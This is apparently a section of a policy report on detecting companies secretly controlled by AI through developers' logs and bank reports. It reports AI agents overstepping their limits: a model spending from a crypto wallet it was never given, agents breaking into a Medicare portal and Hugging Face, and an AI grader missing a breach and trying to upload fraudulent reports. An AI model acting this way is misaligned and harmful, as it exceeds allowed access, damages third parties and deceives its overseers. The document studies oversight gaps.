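Developers don't need a new law to search their own records. OpenAI's recent disclosures give some idea of how quickly developers find problems and how willing they are to report them. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system for disclosing unexpected or concerning behavior by its models, along with six reports. The company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

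OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, on June 26, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made an unauthorized payment to complete a task. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Someone who saw only the payment would presumably not have known that an AI had made it, or why. OpenAI had that information in its records but did not discover the payment until September.

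The delays are easiest to follow in Australia, where the government has released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. An OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The dates below are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

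| Date | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

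OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed billions of old training and evaluation runs. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the review began after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. The record of the Medicare breach had therefore existed for weeks before anyone at the company noticed it.

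OpenAI then waited about another month to tell the agency. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Two other Australian agencies whose websites the models had accessed heard later, on September 18 and 24.

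The first warning may also have been incomplete. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but according to Stanciuc's later account, login credentials were stolen. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the breaches and for its response to them. On October 6 it conceded that it had handled the matter badly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

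OpenAI reported embarrassing failures that the Australian agencies might never have noticed, which is some evidence that it is willing to disclose problems. But it chose what to publish and when, and one company's disclosures are little guide to what other developers find and don't report. The incidents also involved OpenAI's own models, mostly in its own tests. Reporting a paying customer would be harder, because the developer has promised the customer some confidentiality and may lose the customer's business.

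Developers may watch customers' use more closely than OpenAI watched these tests. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says its product safeguards would have identified the models' behavior as unsafe. But those safeguards are for dangerous behavior such as hacking, not routine tasks such as comparing the prices of frying pans. A developer could therefore have a complete record of how its model runs Larkfield but no reason to examine it.

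People also cannot read billions of records themselves, so they need AI models to do most of the reviewing, and those models can fail too. Forlini describes a model that got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The AI model grading its work did not consistently flag this. In another incident, on October 6, an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. OpenAI has since improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs, so it might now find a similar breach much sooner.

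### Companies with no developer's log

A developer has no log if the company uses an open-weight model. The developer of such a model has published the files needed to run it, so anyone can download and use it without an account. The cloud provider would see hours of chip use if Larkfield ran the model on rented computers, but no supplier would see this if the model ran on a computer in Ella's apartment.

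But investigators can seize a computer in Ella's apartment, like the laptops in the North Korean cases. Its disk might hold the same instructions and replies that a developer would otherwise have stored. The investigators would still need another reason to search Ella's home, and the AI system would have to rely on Ella, who would have access to the machine it ran on.

Arbel and colleagues point out that many AI agents already combine several models. If Larkfield used one developer's model to choose stock and another's to write to Ella, neither developer would have the whole record. Knowing where the chips are would help little, because a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world. Investigators would do better to follow the accounts and payments.

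Large purchases of computing are weak evidence by themselves that an AI controls a company. Many honest shops pay for AI to answer customers, write product descriptions and forecast demand. Even an account that runs for days without a human message may belong to an owner who gave clear instructions at the start. Developers sell agents for this purpose, so a developer that treated such activity as suspicious would flag many of its best customers.

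### Connecting developers' records with bank reports

Larkfield's bank can see that the company pays an AI developer, and the developer can see what the AI system does for Larkfield, but the two have no established way to combine their records. The US program that lets banks compare suspicions covers financial institutions, which AI developers normally aren't. An investigator who already suspects Larkfield could get the bank statements, identify the developer and obtain a court order for the account records, if the developer still had them. But neither the bank nor the developer is likely to start that investigation.

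A standing channel would need a way to match customers, such as the tax number or similar identifier on Egan and Heim's list of customer details. Developers could record this number when a company opens an account. The number would not help if the founder had opened the account in his own name, so the developer would also have to ask which company the AI system was working for.

It would also need a rule for when to report. It is hard to judge from messages whether an AI system makes the company's important decisions, and the developer may see only some of the messages. The reports would also need a recipient. Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department that would work with FinCEN. For Larkfield, FinCEN would probably be more useful because it already has the banks' reports and could search for the company in both those and the developer's reports.

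Developers might not comply without penalties. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

The main benefit of a channel would be a second signal fairly independent of the bank's. In the earlier example of 100 hidden companies among 10 million, adding such a signal raised the chance that a flagged company was AI-controlled to about 2%. A developer's report might provide a signal that strong, but it would miss companies that run open-weight models on their own computers.

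Even then, investigators would have to look into roughly 50 honest companies for each one they found that was secretly controlled by AI. If they read the companies' conversations with AI, they would learn far more than they could from a bank statement, perhaps including customers' addresses, complaints about staff and questions about a lawsuit. Some of the people mentioned would never have dealt with the AI developer themselves.

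Private set intersection could reduce the exposure. It lets two organizations find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. Egan and Heim suggest it for computing providers that need to spot a customer who splits a large project among them, since antitrust law may limit what competitors can share. Banks and developers could perhaps use it too, but the companies on both lists, most of them innocent, would still lose some privacy.

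Giving the government access to customers' conversations could also reduce the evidence available. Customers who objected could move to open-weight models on their own computers, and a company with something to hide would have more reason than most to do so. The government might instead receive only account names and payments, and need a court order to see conversations. That would protect honest customers better, but names and payments would rarely be enough to show that an AI system controlled a company, so investigators would need other grounds for the order.
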